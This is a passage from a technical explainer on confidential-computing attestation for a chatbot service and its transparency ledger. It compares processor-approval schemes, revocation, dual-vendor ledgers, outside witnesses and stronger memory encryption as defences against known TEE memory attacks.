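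Audits can't make stolen entries private again. Once outsiders may have the signing key, audits also become harder to interpret, because an operator shown two conflicting roots can blame a thief. A copy or countersignature from before the theft would show which entries existed then, but not who forged the later ones.

### Checking where a processor is

Chuang and colleagues note that some services have responded with location checks or lists of approved processors. The phone could use such a list, or Google's registry of processor identifiers, to reject a server in somebody's office. An attacker with a stolen key can't simply use another processor's identifier, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

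A shorter list of accepted processors gives an attacker far fewer targets. If the phone accepts any of a cloud operator's 50,000 processors, a key stolen from any one of them is enough to deceive it. If it accepts only the three that run the chatbot, the attacker has to break one of those three. A shorter list takes more work to maintain, because the provider must update it before moving the chatbot to a replacement server, even during an outage.

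Several schemes let an organisation vouch for its machines:

| Scheme | Who vouches for a machine | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Works only with SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Designed for Intel's SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report |
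| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | About 5 milliseconds per check, and the organisation has to manage certificates |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks such as physical visits and tamper-evident tags |

Sakurai developed TEE Anchor at Acompany, the company behind CORDE. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. In tests, this check added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36 per cent, to verifying a TDX report. For SGX, where the test included contacting a remote verifier, it added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5 per cent. Patients wouldn't notice either delay. Guarding the building is the expensive part, and the measurements don't include it.

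In Data Center Execution Assurance, Rezabek and colleagues link the TEE's report to a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider, so an attacker has to defeat evidence from two separate sources. They built the design on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud, and their mathematical analysis covers several ways of combining evidence from different machines. AMD's current SEV-SNP lacks some of the run-time measurements the design needs. Sakurai objects that relying on a TPM adds new weaknesses, including known software attacks on TPMs.

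All these schemes bring the host back into the trusted computing base. Rezabek and colleagues do so openly, and argue that a cloud provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. *Attestable Audit* (2026) similarly recommends a neutral host with no incentive to cheat either side. This is sensible when the patient mainly distrusts the application provider, but it does little for a patient who fears the cloud operator or an authority that can give that operator orders.

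Some cloud services also make their evidence hard to check independently. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that cloud attestation replaces direct evidence from hardware with trust in opaque verification services. A user may be told that the cloud provider vouches for a machine but be unable to repeat the provider's checks.

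A location check also can't stop Mior or the extraction of a Milan processor's seed, since both work on a machine that never leaves the data centre. A stolen seed is a particular problem because the thief can use it elsewhere to forge reports that still carry the identifier of an approved processor.

### Revoking stolen keys

An operator that discovers somebody has compromised a processor can ask the vendor to revoke the processor's certificate. In TEE Anchor, the organisation can also withdraw its own approval immediately by adding the processor to a revocation list. Checking that list added less than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests. The phone needs a recent copy, because an attacker could otherwise give it an old list that lacks the revocation.

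Detecting the theft of a key is the harder problem. A report forged with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one, and someone who extracts a key for a targeted attack has no reason to disclose it. Revocation limits the damage only after someone discovers the theft, and the operator who would normally report a compromised machine may be the attacker.

Revoking one chip removes one server from confidential work, but rejecting all Milan processors could be expensive because it would force every customer that uses them to rent newer machines, including customers whose server operators have done nothing wrong.

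### Using two vendors or outside witnesses

Adding AMD nodes to a CCF ledger that runs on Intel could make it less secure. All the nodes have the same signing key, so an attacker could choose whichever processor is easier to break.

It would be safer to run two separate ledgers, one on Intel processors and one on AMD processors, each with its own key. If the phone requires a receipt from both, an attacker has to break both. The provider would have to pay for twice as many nodes, and an outage of either ledger would stop new releases. The second ledger also adds less protection than it seems to, because TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the same weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption. If both ledgers were in one data centre, the same technician could attack both.

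Witnesses outside the data centre address the false receipts more directly. They don't need TEEs, so a stolen ledger key doesn't let the attacker sign for them. However, phones still can't accept new roots if too many witnesses are offline.

Witnesses do not protect confidentiality. An attacker who breaks the ledger can still read its private entries, and one who breaks the chatbot's server can still read conversations. This limit is acceptable for a public log of software approvals because its entries contain no secrets. The chatbot, however, still needs a working TEE, regardless of how many witnesses there are.

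### Stronger memory encryption

The direct fix is to encrypt memory so that the result differs each time a program writes the same data, and so that the processor can detect altered or outdated blocks. This would address the common causes of Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, but it wouldn't prevent a flaw like the one in Mior or protect against someone who opens the processor itself.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode provides part of this. Intel recommends it against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, and supports it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Operators of these machines should probably turn it on, although DDRop's false launch measurement shows that it isn't enough.

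Existing servers can't get the full repair. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the vulnerability, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption engine through a processor update. Customers would have to wait for and buy new processors. Those processors would need extra space and time to track which data are current across up to a terabyte of memory, and Chuang and colleagues say that doing this at scale still needs research.
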